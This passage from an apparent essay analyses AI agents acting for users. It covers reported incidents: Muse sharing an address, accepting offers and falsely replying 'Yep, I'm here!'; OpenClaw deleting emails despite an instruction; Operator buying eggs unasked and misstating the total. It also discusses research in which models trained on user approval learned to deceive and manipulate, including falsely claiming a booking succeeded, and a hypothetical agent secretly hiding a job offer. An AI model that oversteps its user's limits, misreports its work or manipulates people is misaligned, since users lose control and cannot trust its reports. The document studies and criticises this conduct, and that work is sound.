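where d is the difference between the groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation of the answers. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose satisfaction with work has a standard deviation of 2 on a ten-point scale, and that a good find by the agent raises it by 1. If everyone took such a job, d would be 0.5 and 64 people per group would be enough. If only one in five did, the average rise would be 0.2, d would be 0.1, and each group would need 1,600 people. Phone contracts or evening classes would make a cheaper first study, because more people would accept a proposal within the year, but they reveal less about how an agent weighs money against sleep and family.

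The recorded forecasts would show whether the agent's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose 200 people took jobs that the agent was 90% confident they would be glad they took, and 140 of them are glad. Its 90% forecasts were then right only 70% of the time. With the gains and losses assumed earlier for the nurse's application, an agent that can't reach her should apply if the chance she'll be glad is 90%, but not if it is 70%. The optimizer's curse makes some overconfidence likely even if the agent's estimates are right on average.

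The researchers would need to check separately what the agent leaves out. Each month, they could show the user five of the vacancies it had discarded, with all the facts. With 1,600 users, that would produce judgments on 8,000 discarded vacancies a month, enough to estimate how often the agent discards a job its user would have wanted, although five out of ninety would seldom include the one job that a particular nurse would have loved. For pay negotiations, the researchers could replay the recorded offers with a stronger agent and tell the user roughly how much more it would have got. This figure would be less reliable than the rest because the employer's replies to the new agent would have to be simulated.

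A year is a long time in this field, so the developer will probably have replaced the model before the last interview. The researchers could reduce this problem by recruiting new people every few months, giving them the latest version, and comparing each model's early results with its predecessor's.

Gladness is also an imperfect measure of success, because people adapt to what they have. A nurse who moved away for the night job may have made friends there and stopped missing her old life, but she might have been just as glad if she had stayed. The interviewers should therefore also talk to people who turned a proposal down, and compare everyone's answers with what they wrote at the start about the life they hoped for. Suppose the nurse wrote in January that she wanted to see her sister every week. A year later she sees her once a month, sleeps worse than before, and says she would take the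 job again. The agent's proposal would be a success under a theory that relies on her present preferences, but might be a failure under one that gives weight to sleep and family whatever she now says.

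## What has gone wrong when agents acted for their users?

Most experiments so far have used invented users, who lose nothing when an agent makes a mistake. Since early 2025, real users and journalists have also described agents that spent money, deleted email or made appointments without the user's knowledge. The best documented of these cases involves a computer keyboard.

### A keyboard for sale

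In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user’s address, finalised a sale deal* describes screenshots in which one item, a Logitech keyboard, was priced at $15. Muse bargained with a buyer, agreed a price and gave him Robb's home address. The buyer said he would try to come between eight and ten that evening.

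The buyer arrived at about 9:15 and sent several messages. Robb was out and knew nothing about the visit, but Muse answered from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!" The buyer left angry at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse apologised to the buyer in Robb's name and offered to complete the sale another day. It also told Robb what had happened, and he replied, "You gotta never do that ever again."

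Robb first said that Muse had done all this without permission, and TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reported it that way on 28 September. But Sood (2026) wrote the same day, in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, that Meta was still investigating and that Muse might have acted on permission it already had.

Muse did have permission to share the pickup address. After David Singleton, a Meta executive, got involved, Robb explained that he had given this permission without realising. According to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*, Muse had drafted a standard reply to buyers that included the address. Robb had ticked "allow always" instead of "allow one time", so Muse sent the reply to everyone who made an offer. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, an Associated Press report from October, adds that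 he had expected Muse to check with him before it shared the address or accepted an offer, whatever he had ticked.

In a second case from the same report, Robb had set a minimum price for an item, but Muse apparently suggested to a buyer that he would take $100 less. Meta acknowledged the error but did not explain it. Robb has since made up with the keyboard's buyer and disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he would consider reconnecting it.

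### What kind of mistake was each act?

Outsiders can't see why Muse did any of this, so the last column of the table is inferred from Muse's actions and what Robb later said.

| What Muse did | What Robb had allowed or wanted | Probable kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sent his address to everyone who made an offer | He had ticked "allow always" but expected Muse to check first | Misreading |
| Accepted a low offer for the keyboard | He expected Muse to check first | Misreading, or a scope error if his permission covered only the standard reply |
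| Let the buyer come that evening without telling Robb | He was out and would have wanted to know | Misreading |
| Wrote "Yep, I'm here!" | He was not there | Factual error |
| Suggested a price $100 below his minimum for another item | He had set the minimum himself | Scope error |

The disclosure of Robb's address is the hardest case to classify. Muse stayed within its authority if Robb authorised everything the setting covered, but made a scope error if he authorised only what he thought he was allowing. Either way, Muse mistakenly acted as if he were content for strangers to have his address without his being told.

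Robb consented when he set up the listing. He could see the text of the reply, but he didn't know who would receive it, what price Muse would accept or which evening the buyer would choose. A request that read "Sell the keyboard to this buyer for $15, pickup at your home tonight between eight and ten?" would have let him stop the sale if he objected to the buyer, the price or the time.

The same setting could hurt the nurse more. If she ticked it for a message to recruiters that names her current ward, the agent might send the message to a recruiter who also works for her hospital.

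The other two mistakes need different remedies. An ordinary program can compare a price with a minimum and block any message that goes below it. To avoid the false "I'm here", Muse needed to know where Robb was, or to tell the buyer that it didn't know. (What an agent owes to the people it deals with is a separate question from what it owes its user.)

### How readily do people choose "always share"?

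Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied how people use such settings. They recruited 205 American adults and kept the answers of 203. Participants imagined training a future personal assistant and decided, for each task, such as planning a trip, which of their data it could share with which app. They could answer "yes, always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "no, never share".

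Each participant made many decisions, and 95.1% of participants chose "always share" at least once. On average, they chose it in only about a third of their decisions. How often they chose it varied a good deal with the subject.

| Domain | Decisions to always share | Decisions to never share |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% |
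| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 8.6% |
| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% |

Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* presents the entertainment and finance figures as shares of participants, but in the paper they are average shares of decisions.

In 5 of the 20 permission questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need. The proportion of participants who chose "always share" at least once was 82.8% on the 15 questions without this mistake and 74.4% on the 5 with it. Wu and colleagues suggest that some people become more cautious when they notice an error. Part of the fall may be because participants had fewer chances to choose "always share" in 5 questions than in 15. The refusals are better evidence of caution, because the proportion who chose "never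 share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8% even though there were fewer questions in which to choose it.

Many people still missed the mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that the task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. Even when they recognised that the task didn't need it, they shared it in more than a third of cases. Only 3% of participants never shared anything unnecessary, even though the researchers had asked them about their privacy concerns beforehand and warned them with every question that the assistant might request too much. But nobody's real data was at stake, which may have made participants more willing to share than they would be with their own.

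As a remedy, Wu and colleagues propose a second program that learns from a user's permission decisions and makes later ones for her. Their program predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% of those it was most confident about. With the gains and losses assumed earlier for the nurse's application, acting was better than asking a careful user only if the agent had more than a 97.5% chance of being right, so even the confident predictions would not justify deciding without asking her. *PrivacySIM (2026)*, which reuses the study's data, stresses how much people differ, and that the same person may share her location with one app and refuse it to another.

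The study covers only access to data. It gives a fair idea of how someone like Robb comes to release his address, but participants never decided whether to let an assistant accept a price or make an appointment for them.

### An instruction that got lost

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had been more careful than Robb. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted hundreds of emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

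Yue said the problem was that her inbox was too big. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent replaces the earlier part with a shorter version, a process called compaction. She reported that her instruction disappeared during compaction. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which had too little text to trigger compaction.

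This was a scope error even if every deleted email was junk, because she had kept the decision for herself. She had also searched OpenClaw's settings files beforehand and removed every instruction to be proactive that she could find, though she said she might have missed one.

This kind of loss becomes more likely under a standing mandate. If the nurse tells her agent in January never to contact her present employer, by June that instruction is among the oldest text the agent has, followed by hundreds of advertisements. The prohibition would be safer in a separate program that checks every outgoing message, for the same reason that Carey wanted a separate shutdown module. After the deletions, OpenClaw wrote a rule into its memory that it must get approval first, but the rule protects Yue only if the agent reads and follows it.

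The reported damage grew as people retold the story. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a conference in Barcelona that the agent "deleted her entire inbox", but in the earlier report it deleted hundreds of emails.

### Eggs and a dating profile

Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* tested Operator, an early agent from OpenAI, in February 2025. He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". In his account, which the NZ Herald republished, Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. It then switched to the delivery service Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. With a tip and fees for delivery, priority, service and a bag, he paid $31.43, but Operator told him the total was $19.68.

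Fowler had asked for a search, so the purchase was a scope error, while the wrong total was a factual error. He had logged in so Operator could see prices and hadn't thought about the credit card saved in the account. OpenAI admitted that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards, which required his confirmation before any purchase. The AI Incident Database also records the case as *Incident 1028*. Operator was a preview version, so its failure rate would be a poor guide to that of the agents on sale in late 2026.

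Only one of the well-documented cases involves an agent pursuing an opportunity in its user's private life. Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, told his OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, "and other platforms". The agent created a profile for him on a dating site where agents look for partners for their users, and began screening candidates. In *When machines do the flirting*, a February 2026 AFP report in The Straits Times, Luo says, "Yes, I am looking for love." But he had not expected the agent to do this, and he said the profile didn't show who he really was.

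A dating site is arguably one of the "other platforms", so the agent may have followed its instruction to the letter. Luo was even looking for love. But he had wanted to explore what the software could do, and the agent treated his instruction as a reason to look for a partner in his name. An agent can correctly identify what someone wants without that person wanting its help. Similarly, the nurse may want a better job without wanting her agent to introduce her to anyone. She might want to make the first approach herself, to a ward manager she already knows.

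### More reports about Muse

James Frakes, who sells vacant land in Los Angeles, had given Muse clearer limits than Robb did. It could follow up with buyers who had stopped replying, but had to flag any offer or negotiation to him. Muse answered questions well for a couple of days. Then, overnight, it sent a dozen buyers the message "$1" about parcels that typically sell for $20,000 to $100,000. Meta says a "display error" put the wrong characters into some outgoing messages and that it has fixed the problem, according to *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?*, a *Wall Street Journal* column in Hindustan Times.

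If Meta is right, Muse was sending the reminders Frakes had allowed, and a fault garbled them into something that looked like an offer. In that case, Muse had not misjudged what he would accept. An approval step might not have helped, because the fault could have changed a correct draft after he approved it.

In November, Reuters reported on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse. One employee, who used Muse to check fishing weather and tides, received two bank balances from it, though he had never connected a bank account or discussed banking with it. He feared that the balances were another customer's. According to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, Meta called these "isolated incidents" and said many of the suspected leaks were hallucinations, meaning details the model had made up. Reuters could not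 establish whether the balances were real. They were wrong for the employee either way, but if they were real, Muse had also exposed someone else's accounts.

Another employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without authorisation, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*. PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) also mentions the booking, but it probably relies on the same posts, so it adds little confirmation. Without seeing the employee's instruction, nobody can tell whether Muse ignored a limit or, as in Robb's case, used a permission its user had unknowingly given.

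Muse reminded a third employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The reminder may well have been useful to her, but she had not knowingly let Muse read her messages. A colleague found that Muse had access to notifications by default on Android phones. Reuters, working with Signal and the AI Now Institute, confirmed that Muse could read messages through those notifications, and on a Mac through permissions granted during setup. Muse failed when asked to do the same on an iPhone.

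Meta says that Muse reads other apps only with explicit permission. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, disputes this because Muse's Mac app copied his text messages, although he is certain he had refused. Singleton replied that copying messages is optional. Aten answered that even if he had clicked something by accident, a system that surprises people in this way is badly designed. The same argument applies to Robb, who did give permission and was still surprised.

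### When the agent got it right

Agents often do what their users hoped. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, a writer describes giving Muse his personal email account and asking whether he had missed anything pressing. Muse found a message about an unreleased product that interested him and drafted a reply. It wrote that he wanted a meeting or a call, which he didn't, so he had Muse remove that and then send the reply. He also describes how Muse noticed, without being asked, that a coming holiday would leave him little time to meet a deadline.

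With the draft, as with Robb's keyboard, Muse wrongly assumed that its user was happy to meet someone. The writer read the draft and lost perhaps a minute, while Robb saw nothing until the buyer had gone.

Operator succeeded at another task for Fowler in the same week as the eggs. He asked it to find a cheaper internet plan, and it offered him one at $13 a month. He checked the page and saw "−$13", a discount on the $68 he was paying. When he asked for the full price, Operator calculated it correctly and found in the small print that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period, which made the plan a bad deal. *Wall Street Journal* columnist Nicole Nguyen had OpenAI's dots open the right pages to cancel several subscriptions, but she made the final click herself.

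These users were all testing a new product and watched it closely. Over a year of daily use, they would probably have read fewer drafts. As the earlier calculation showed, a question that is otherwise worth asking can leave users worse off if they approve carelessly.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

No public source says how many tasks agents attempt, so we can't work out how often they fail. Suppose each of Muse's estimated 2.5 million daily users gave it one task a day. There would be 250 serious failures a day if one task in 10,000 went badly wrong, and 25,000 if one in 100 did. Newspapers would print a handful of stories in either case. The internal posts at Meta don't help much, since many came from a group where employees go to report faults.

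The failures that reach the public are also unusual. Robb makes videos about technology and had screenshots. Yue's post drew almost 10 million views partly because her job is AI safety. Published successes are selected in a similar way, because reviewers choose the tasks and write about the striking results.

The filter probably hides misreadings more than other mistakes. An unauthorised purchase shows up on a card statement, and a deleted inbox is hard to miss. But if Robb had been at home that evening, he might have handed over the keyboard for a little less than he wanted and thought no more about it. The nurse can't complain about a good post that her agent wrongly left off her list, because she doesn't know about it. Most published cases are scope errors or factual errors, but we would expect that even if misreadings were far more common.

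Muse keeps a record of what it has done for each user, so Meta could invite a random sample of users to review their records and mark any actions they would not have wanted, including small ones that nobody posts about. This would show how often Muse took unwanted actions, but not how often it wrongly passed over opportunities.

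## May an agent go against what its user wants, or change it?

An agent may pass over an opportunity on purpose because it predicts that the user would take it and regret it. Suppose a new private clinic offers the nurse a post at 30% more than her current pay. She has six weeks of savings and is sick of her ward, so the agent expects her to accept within the hour. The clinic has enough money for nine months, so the agent also expects her to be out of work by the following winter. It archives the offer without telling her.

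Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices, without their consent, for their own good. An agent may well predict correctly what would be good for its user. Milli and colleagues showed in simulations that a robot with the right model of an erratic person can serve her better by disobeying her. But they measured only whether the robot or the person picks the better option, and the debate about paternalism is also about who is entitled to pick.

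### Four ways to interfere

The mildest thing an agent can do is correct a factual mistake. If the nurse believes that the clinic belongs to the regional hospital group, which would make its funding secure, the agent can tell her that it doesn't. She would want to know this, and the decision is still hers. But if the agent corrects only the mistakes that make the clinic look good and leaves the ones that make it look bad, it is steering her, even though everything it tells her is true.

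An agent can also hold its user to a rule she set earlier. Suppose the nurse told it in January, "Never let me accept a job on the day of a bad shift." In June, after a bad shift, she orders it to accept the clinic's offer. If it refuses until the next morning, it puts her earlier instruction ahead of her later one. Ulysses makes a similar arrangement in Homer's *Odyssey* when he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas, so that he can hear the Sirens and survive. The nurse made her rule for this situation, which gives it some authority over her present wish. But she may also have spent three weeks thinking about the clinic, and the offer may expire at midnight. She could reduce the risk of losing a job she had carefully considered by letting herself cancel the rule with a few hours' notice.

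A third way is to steer the user by choosing what she sees first. The agent lists five posts, starting with a safe one at a hospital with a pleasant garden and ending with the clinic, under the heading "higher risk". Everything it writes is true, and she can read all of it, but she will probably pay most attention to the top of the list.

Finally, an agent can override a settled choice. Suppose the nurse has read the clinic's accounts, slept on the offer and talked to her sister. She tells the agent to accept the offer, but the agent declines it.

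Archiving the offer has the same effect as that refusal but is harder to discover. The nurse would learn of the refusal when she called the clinic, and could then dismiss the agent.

### Mill and Feinberg on protecting people from themselves

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over adults against their will only to prevent harm to others. He wrote that a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Mill was writing about governments and public opinion, which the nurse can't dismiss as she can an agent, but his reasons still apply to her case.

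One reason not to override a person's wishes is that she knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders do, so outsiders who interfere usually get it wrong. This reason is weaker for an agent that has read her email for years and the clinic's accounts that morning, because it may have more information about the clinic than she does. But digital twins predicted people's answers to unfamiliar questions only slightly better than a model given no information about those people, so the agent is probably much worse at judging how she would weigh a year of good pay against a spell of unemployment.

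Mill also thought that people develop their judgement by using it, as they develop their muscles. This reason becomes stronger as agents improve. A nurse whose agent removes every risky offer without telling her gets no practice at judging risk, and will be worse at it when she has to judge an offer alone.

Mill did allow some interference. If someone is about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the person crossing doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander may warn him but not stop him, since only the person crossing can judge whether it is worth the risk. The clinic is like the risky bridge, because it may find new money before the nine months are up, and the agent has plenty of time to warn her. If the "clinic" were a fraud asking for her bank details, the agent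 could fairly hold back her reply for the minute it takes to tell her.

Joel Feinberg developed this line of thought in *Harm to Self* (1986). He defended soft paternalism, which permits interference when a choice is not voluntary enough, for example because the person is misinformed, drunk or under pressure. It also permits interfering for long enough to find out whether a choice is voluntary. He rejected hard paternalism, which would protect competent adults even from fully voluntary choices. He also held that a choice has to be more fully voluntary when the possible harm is greater or harder to reverse. On this view, an agent can book a restaurant table without checking the nurse's state of mind, but should check before resigning from her permanent post on her behalf.

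Such a check could be short. Before sending the acceptance, the agent could ask, "The clinic's funding runs out in March. Do you still want the job?" If she says yes and is plainly fit to decide, the agent has learned what it was entitled to learn and should send the acceptance. Soft paternalism does not justify archiving the offer, because an agent that hides a choice never learns whether the user would have made it voluntarily.

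The weakness of soft paternalism is that nearly every choice involves some ignorance and some passing mood. The nurse wants to leave partly because she is exhausted, which is also evidence that the ward is bad for her. An agent that treats her exhaustion as an impairment could keep delaying her decision until she gives up. Its designers could prevent this by letting it delay each decision only once, for a stated reason and for at most a day.

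Some philosophers defend hard paternalism, including Sarah Conly. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argued that people are so bad at choosing the means to their own ends that governments should sometimes forbid bad means, such as cigarettes, when doing so does more good than harm. By this reasoning, if the nurse's aim is a secure income, the clinic is a bad means to it. But a smoking ban is public and applies to everyone, and voters can repeal it. An agent's hidden filter has none of these safeguards, and the agent may be wrong about her aim.

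### Nudges and opportunities

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended a gentler approach in *Nudge* (2008). People's choices depend on how the options are arranged, and someone has to arrange them. A cafeteria manager, for example, must put some dish at the front. Thaler and Sunstein argue that she may as well choose an arrangement that leaves people better off by their own judgment, as long as every dish stays available and easy to take.

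The argument applies well to a shortlist. The agent can't show the nurse five jobs without putting one first, and no order is neutral, so it may list the clinic last for her sake. But it must not archive the clinic's offer, because an option she can't see is no longer easy to take.

Thaler and Sunstein also say, borrowing a test from the philosopher John Rawls, that people who design such arrangements should be willing to defend them in public. An agent would pass this test if it could tell the nurse, "I put the clinic last because its funding runs out in March," but not if the order worked only as long as the nurse didn't notice it.

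The phrase "as judged by themselves" is hard to apply because the nurse may judge the clinic one way today, another way after reading its accounts, and a third way a year later. The economist Robert Sugden, who with Infante and Lecouteux doubted that people have a hidden set of coherent preferences, drew a more radical conclusion in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He argues that if there is no true preference to serve, an adviser should stop trying to choose well for people and help them have more opportunities. According to his opportunity criterion, a person is better placed when she gains options without losing any, whether or not her preferences are coherent or stable. Sugden treats her as responsible for her choices over time, including the ones she later regrets.

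By this criterion, the nurse is better placed choosing among four safe posts and the clinic than among the four alone, even if she would take the clinic's offer and regret it. She can still ask for a filter, and if she tells the agent, "Don't show me anything with less than two years' funding," it serves her by obeying.

The criterion can't rank two sets when neither contains the other, such as five safe posts and five adventurous ones, so the agent can't use it to decide which posts to show. It also doesn't account for attention. A list of all ninety-five vacancies gives the nurse the most opportunity by this criterion, but she may read only the first six. The agent could come closer to what Sugden wants by keeping the discarded vacancies in a searchable list, with a one-line reason for discarding each. It should show her an actual offer with a deadline directly, since she has no reason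 to look for it.

Mill, Feinberg, Thaler and Sunstein, and Sugden would therefore all object to the hidden offer. They disagree about what the agent may do once it has told her.

### Opportunities that change the person

In the examples so far, the nurse's values stayed the same whatever she chose. Suppose a medical charity offers her a year at a field hospital in a war zone. She may come back caring less about money and more about the work, or so worn down that she wants only a quiet life.

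The philosopher L. A. Paul described such choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as tasting an unfamiliar fruit, teach a person something she could not have learned without having them. Some also change what she cares about. Paul's main real example of a choice that does both is having a first child, and her imaginary one is becoming a vampire. Every vampire says that the new life is wonderful, but he is judging it by a vampire's tastes. The nurse can't work out how good the year would be by imagining it, and the values she would judge it by now may not be the ones she has afterwards.

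An agent might offer statistics instead, for example that nine in ten nurses who went are glad they did. Statistics are useful evidence about danger, pay and how often people come home early. They are weaker evidence about whether the nurse should go, because the year had changed the people who answered. Paul suggests that someone can choose such an experience to discover what her life and preferences would become, or decline it because she doesn't want to discover that. The agent can ask the nurse which of these she wants, but it can't find the answer by searching her email.

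Richard Pettigrew tried to keep a calculation in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group, and proposes that she choose by a weighted average of their values. In a simple version, with weights w that add up to 1, an option is worth

w(past) × u(past) + w(present) × u(present) + w(future) × u(future)

where each u is the value of the option to that self, and the future self is the one that the option would produce. Suppose the nurse's selves score the two options like this:

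| Self | Staying at home | Going to the field hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 7 | 3 |
| Present | 5 | 4 |
| Future, after that choice | 6 | 9 |

With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, going is worth 6.3 and staying 5.9, so she should go. If the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 instead, staying is worth 5.7 and going 5.3, so she should stay. Her past self counts because she may have made plans and sacrifices that going would waste.

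The method makes the disagreement between her selves explicit, which is an advantage over a single score. But the answer depends on the weights, which she would have to choose using her present values. The selves' scores must also be on the same scale, so that a 9 from the future nurse means as much as a 9 from the present one.

Another problem is that an agent using the formula could score well by lowering its user's standards, either directly or by finding experiences that lower them. If an experience makes someone easy to please, her future self gives high scores to nearly everything, so the option that led to that experience looks better even though her life has not otherwise improved. A designer could give less weight to a self that manipulation had produced, but would then need a separate test for manipulation.

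### When training rewards changing the user

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues show how ordinary training objectives can reward an agent for manipulating people, even if nobody designed it to. Mathematical models of decision-making usually score outcomes with one fixed reward function, but theirs uses a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current values. θ can change over time, including through the AI's actions, and the same event can get a different score when θ is different.

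A simplified version of the nurse's case covers two years. She keeps her day job in the first year, and in the second she either stays in it or takes the night job in another city. By her present values, a year in the day job is worth 6 and a year in the night job is worth 2. The agent could spend the first year sending her stories about high earners and praising her whenever she opens a well-paid listing. By the end of that year, her values would have changed so that the day job is worth 5 and the night job 9. She would then take the night job. The table gives the two-year total for three ways of scoring the agent.

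| Values used to score the agent | Leaves her values alone | Changes her values |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has in each year | 12 | 15 |
| Those she ends up with | 12 | 14 |
| Those she started with | 12 | 8 |

In the first two rows, the agent scores higher by changing its user. Training on users' approval works similarly, because a user rates an agent by the values she has at the time.

Scoring the agent by the values the nurse started with can reward it for resisting changes that follow from her own choices. Suppose she chooses to take an evening course, discovers a love of intensive care, and accepts the same night job for its training. If the numbers are the same as before, her new life again scores 8 against 12 by her original values, so the agent would gain by talking her out of the course. This case differs from the earlier one in how her values came to change, which the scores don't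 reflect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight natural objectives and concludes that each may either fail to avoid undesirable influence or be too risk-averse for practical use.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to earn approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to deceive and manipulate them. A booking assistant, for example, learned to claim success when a booking had failed. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, models learned to recognise and target them while treating everyone else properly, so a developer who checked a few typical conversations would have seen nothing wrong. Extra safety training and a second model that filtered out bad answers helped in some settings but led to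 subtler manipulation in others.

The users in this experiment were invented, and the researchers trained their models directly on approval, while companies combine it with many other signals. But a milder version of the problem has appeared in a released product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery.

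*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude for what it calls disempowerment potential. Its examples include a model that confirms a user's belief that others are persecuting him, one that passes final moral judgement on a third party, and one that writes a whole personal message, which the user then appears to send word for word. Severe forms occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships and lifestyle, and they rose over time.

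If the rate were as high as one in a thousand, someone who had five conversations a day would average about two of these a year, though some users would have many more and most would have none. The figure measures potential, so it doesn't show how many people came to believe or do something they would otherwise have rejected. It also describes conversations, in which the user still has to act. An agent with a standing mandate could write the nurse's message telling her sister that she is moving away, and send it after a single tap.

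Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would reward the behaviour the researchers were trying to detect.

### Empowerment

Some researchers have tried to avoid judging the user's preferences. *AvE* (2020), short for "Assistance via Empowerment", proposes that an agent help a user by increasing her ability to affect her surroundings, without inferring her goal. For example, clearing a corridor helps her whichever room she is heading for.

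Empowerment measures how much a person's actions influence what happens later. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) builds on the mutual information between the two,

I(a_H; s₊)

where a_H is the person's action and s₊ is a future state of the world. Mutual information tells us how much we learn about one thing from knowing another, and we can measure it in bits. Suppose the nurse is equally likely to stay in her job or apply for one new post. If every application succeeds, her action completely determines where she works, and her empowerment is 1 bit. If only half succeed, it is 0.31 bits. By helping her write an application that is sure to succeed, the agent would raise her empowerment from 0.31 to 1, and it could do this without knowing whether she wants the post.

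The 2024 paper proves a link between this measure and what the person wants. When the future counts for nearly as much as the present, the agent's empowerment objective gives a lower bound on the square of the person's expected reward, in a version of reward that also gives credit for varied behaviour. Increasing empowerment therefore raises a guaranteed minimum, but the reward itself may not rise by as much. In its simplest form, the proof assumes that, before any evidence, the person is as likely to want one outcome as another. This assumption does not fit nurses looking for jobs, because nearly all of them prefer a well-staffed ward to a dangerous one.

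Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their assistant helps people write code by completing the predictable parts and stopping when the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them more often. A job-hunting agent could work in the same way, filling in the nurse's registration number and work history but leaving her start date blank. The study was small, and its results may not carry over to job applications, because a programmer can delete a bad line of code immediately.

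Counting options also gives strange results when some of them are worthless. If the nurse is certain to get whichever of eight jobs she chooses, and is equally likely to choose each, her empowerment is 3 bits. Adding one superb job raises it to 3.17 bits, while adding eight dreadful ones raises it to 4 bits. Sugden's criterion avoids this because it compares a set of options only with a larger set that contains it.

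The measure can also undervalue commitment. When the nurse signs a contract, she gives up other futures she could have reached, so an agent that only maximised empowerment might keep her from ever signing one. Some options harm people just by being available, as the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982). For example, once the nurse's manager knows that she could work nights, the nurse has to justify refusing.

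Giving one person more options can also leave someone else with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, placed an assistant and two people in small simulated worlds. When the assistant maximised one person's empowerment, it could greatly reduce the other's influence and rewards. Maximising their joint empowerment reduced this harm, but the person the assistant was meant to help then did less well. Similarly, when an agent holds a spare post for the nurse, other applicants can't take it.

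Empowerment is more convincing as a check on an agent than as its goal. An agent that doesn't know what the nurse values can still notice that resigning, moving house or offending a former employer would close off many of her options, and ask her before doing anything like that.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the company that trains Claude, wants it to behave. When Claude helps someone, it should consider what she immediately wants, her deeper goal, the standards she takes for granted, her right to decide matters within her own life, and her long-term flourishing. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude may say so but should then try to fix it her way. On the same principle, it could tell the nurse that the clinic is a bad risk and then accept the job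 for her.

The constitution also warns Claude against encouraging people to rely on it when this isn't in their interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind that "a person would endorse on reflection", which is an everyday version of informed preference. The nurse would probably endorse leaving the job advertisements to an agent, but she might not endorse letting it decide how she breaks the news to her sister. The constitution calls paternalism and moralising disrespectful, but also warns that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment. It gives no formula for balancing these concerns, and calls the question of how much latitude to give users "frankly, a difficult one".

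OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on explicit rules. A model may politely push back when a request goes against the user's best interests, but it should respect her final decision. When it acts for her, it must stay within the scope they have agreed on, even if going beyond it seems to be in her best interest. If it thinks a wider scope would help, it should ask for one. Under these rules, an agent may not turn down a job on the nurse's behalf because it thinks it knows better.

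By default, the model also may not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, so it may not hide the clinic's offer. The user, or a developer who builds a product on the model, can lift this rule with an explicit instruction. A separate rule forbids steering the user towards "an agenda of its own", including by selective emphasis. It is less clear whether listing the clinic last purely for the nurse's sake would break this rule.

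OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates to the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. Much of the new material concerns teenagers, and the notes mention no change to the rules on scope or on the user's final decision. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company wants models to follow instructions instead of pursuing the good of humanity on their own. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This argument concerns power, so unlike Mill's argument from knowledge, it would still hold if the model's judgement were excellent.

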